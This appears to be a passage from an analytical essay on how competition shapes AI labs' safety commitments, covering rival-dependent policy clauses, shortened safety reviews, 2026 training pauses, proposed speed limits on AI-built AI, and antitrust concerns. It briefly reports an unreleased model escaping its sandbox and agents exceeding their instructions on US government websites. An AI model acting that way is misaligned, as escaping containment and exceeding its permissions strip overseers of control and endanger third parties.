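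But many people care about harming others, and someone who would gamble with their own winnings might refuse to gamble with everyone's. The experiment didn't give participants that choice. They were also strangers playing for modest sums, while the head of an AI company answers to a board, investors and regulators. The experiment is useful evidence that seeing one player take risks can lead another to do the same, but we can't use it to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

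### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have put a similar reaction in writing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics of the update singled out the clause allowing these adjustments, according to Fortune (2025).

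OpenAI could reasonably argue that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, strict limits on its own model prevent little harm and drive away legitimate customers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds similar reasoning in the safety frameworks of six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. GovAI points out that a company may not know enough about a rival's model to judge whether the rival's safeguards are weaker. Also, if every developer stays only slightly stricter than the most careless one, the most careless one sets the standard for all of them.

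Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

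The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the reasoning more fully. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for the possibility that it might be the only developer to keep its promise, whereas players in the experiment copied a rival that had already abandoned its safeguards.

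In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with its own judgment that the benefits exceed the risks, but credits the company for changing its promise openly instead of quietly breaking it later.

Promises that depend on what rivals do can also make a company more careful. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own AI until it has done so.

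In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called it vital that all frontier developers work together towards stronger security. It has since raised its own requirements without waiting for a common standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, finds that the new version requires stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

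### Shorter tests

The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers now had days to examine a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date.

Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and later said that automated tests had made its reviews faster. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, since a machine can run thousands of checks overnight. But some dangerous abilities take time to find, because a tester may need weeks to work out how to get the best performance from a model. A fixed launch date also leaves no extra time to investigate an unexpected result.

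### Did OpenAI lose ground by pausing?

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Axios, this pause covered some reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks.

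The second pause came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. It later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

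OpenAI did not fall behind on public tests. It was level with Anthropic at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in October and roughly level again in mid-November.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the index could hardly have detected the loss. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At 14 points a year, 25 days of progress is worth

14 × 25 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 point

which is well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. The true cost was probably smaller, since OpenAI's researchers moved other work onto most of the chips that the August restrictions freed. OpenAI might have been slightly ahead in November if it had never paused. Still, a company can evidently stop some of its frontier training for a week or two without dropping out of the race.

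OpenAI's motives were probably mixed. Lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down after a series of incidents, and a worse incident could have delayed OpenAI by far more than 11 days. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to save capacity for existing ones.

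### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to make its AI safer and still finish first, as the leader does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic has committed to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

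When the leaders are close together, the commitment is hard to trigger and Anthropic is free to carry on. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which is one way for a model to count as highly capable. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within days, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor was close.

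Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down in some ways. It had planned to begin training its next models in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, the company moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

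Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Top models on the Epoch Capabilities Index have held first place for a median of seven weeks. It is too early to tell whether the delay will hurt Anthropic. A day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed a jump in the performance of its Gemini models to AI's contribution to its own development, so at least one rival showed no obvious sign of slowing down.

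### A 90-day wait and an eight-day lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

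Taken at face value, 90 days is far longer than most leads among the top American companies. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, was alone at the top for eight days. A company that stopped all work for 90 days would usually lose its lead.

But the company wouldn't have to stop work. Its researchers could still use their older models and would only miss the extra help from the new one. Roughly,

days lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up from the new model)

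where the speed-up is how much faster research goes with the new model than with the old one.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If each new model makes research only 10% faster, a 90-day wait sets research back about eight days, roughly the length of Fable 5.2's lead. The setback grows as AI takes over more of the work. If AI could otherwise build a successor every month, waiting 90 days before each attempt would lengthen the cycle from one month to four. The rule therefore slows research only a little now but would slow it a lot during an intelligence explosion, which is when Amodei wants a slowdown.

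A wait that applied only to American companies would also reduce their lead over China, which most measurements put at four to seven months. One wait would leave most of that lead intact, but repeated waits would reduce it further. With three much stronger models a year, each making research 1.5 times as fast as the last did, American companies would lose about three months a year. At that rate, their lead might disappear in one to two and a half years, though it might last somewhat longer because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

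Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with competitors. The difference also fits the formal models, in which a company slows down less on its own than it would agree to under a rule for everyone. Amodei calls the 14-day period an experiment and may lengthen it.

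Outsiders can't see which model a company uses for its research, so a waiting period would be easy to break. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and describes this as the key step for verifying any agreement on pace. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators.

### From a letter to an accord

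Support for a slower pace spread quickly within the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September, Sam Altman had raised the idea at a staff meeting of a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's rivals, and other major developers had supported Amodei's call. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers remained divided.

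On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence".) Reuters reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. None of these commitments limits how fast a company can develop AI. A few days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

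Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because competition law forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim makes some sense from a customer's point of view, because an agreement to delay better models would look much like a cartel holding back better products.

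Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work could go ahead without one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law like the one Amodei proposes would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

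### Would a speed limit protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that such laws would mainly protect the companies asking for them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

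The charge is most convincing for the costs of audits and evaluators. A company with $80 billion in revenue could easily afford them, but they might stop a startup from building a frontier model. A general slowdown could also help today's leaders keep their customers, because competitors would have fewer chances to overtake them with a better model.

That argument is less convincing for the waiting period. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company far behind could train its models without waiting and catch up. A leader that wanted to shut out competitors would choose a different rule. Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantages before any law required it to, although a six-week delay is a small sacrifice if it helps bring in rules that last for years.

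A rule that serves a company's interests isn't necessarily bad, either. A speed limit could both protect Anthropic's profits and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Congress could keep most of the benefit and limit the harm to competition by exempting small developers and having someone other than the leading companies set the standards.

### A decisive prize or ordinary competition?

A company racing for a decisive advantage through automated research, rather than for customers, would hurry its internal work and might keep its best model to itself. It would have much less reason to rush a public release, except to raise money for chips. Commercial pressure therefore seems to explain short tests before a launch, OpenAI's rival clause (which deals with released products), and Anthropic's choice of 14 days over 60.

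Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is harder to classify. The company feared losing its influence and its ability to do safety research. Ordinary competition would create the same risk in any fast-moving market where customers and investors leave companies that stop advancing, but the fear is greater for someone who expects the next few years to decide how AI turns out.

The clearest signs that people believe winning the race brings a decisive advantage are in arguments about countries. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Trump rejected slowing down because "we're leading China by a lot". Neither claimed that one American company would dominate the others.

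The pauses suggest that companies don't expect a few weeks to decide everything. A company certain that the first to automate its research would win everything would be reluctant to give up six weeks while its closest rival was level with it. It might still do so if it thought the decisive period was some way off, or that careless AI would destroy what it hoped to win. A rival pulling well ahead during Anthropic's delay would test this better. If Anthropic were mainly worried about sales, it could keep its waiting period and cut its prices, but if it believed the leader was about to win everything, it would have a strong reason to drop the wait at once.
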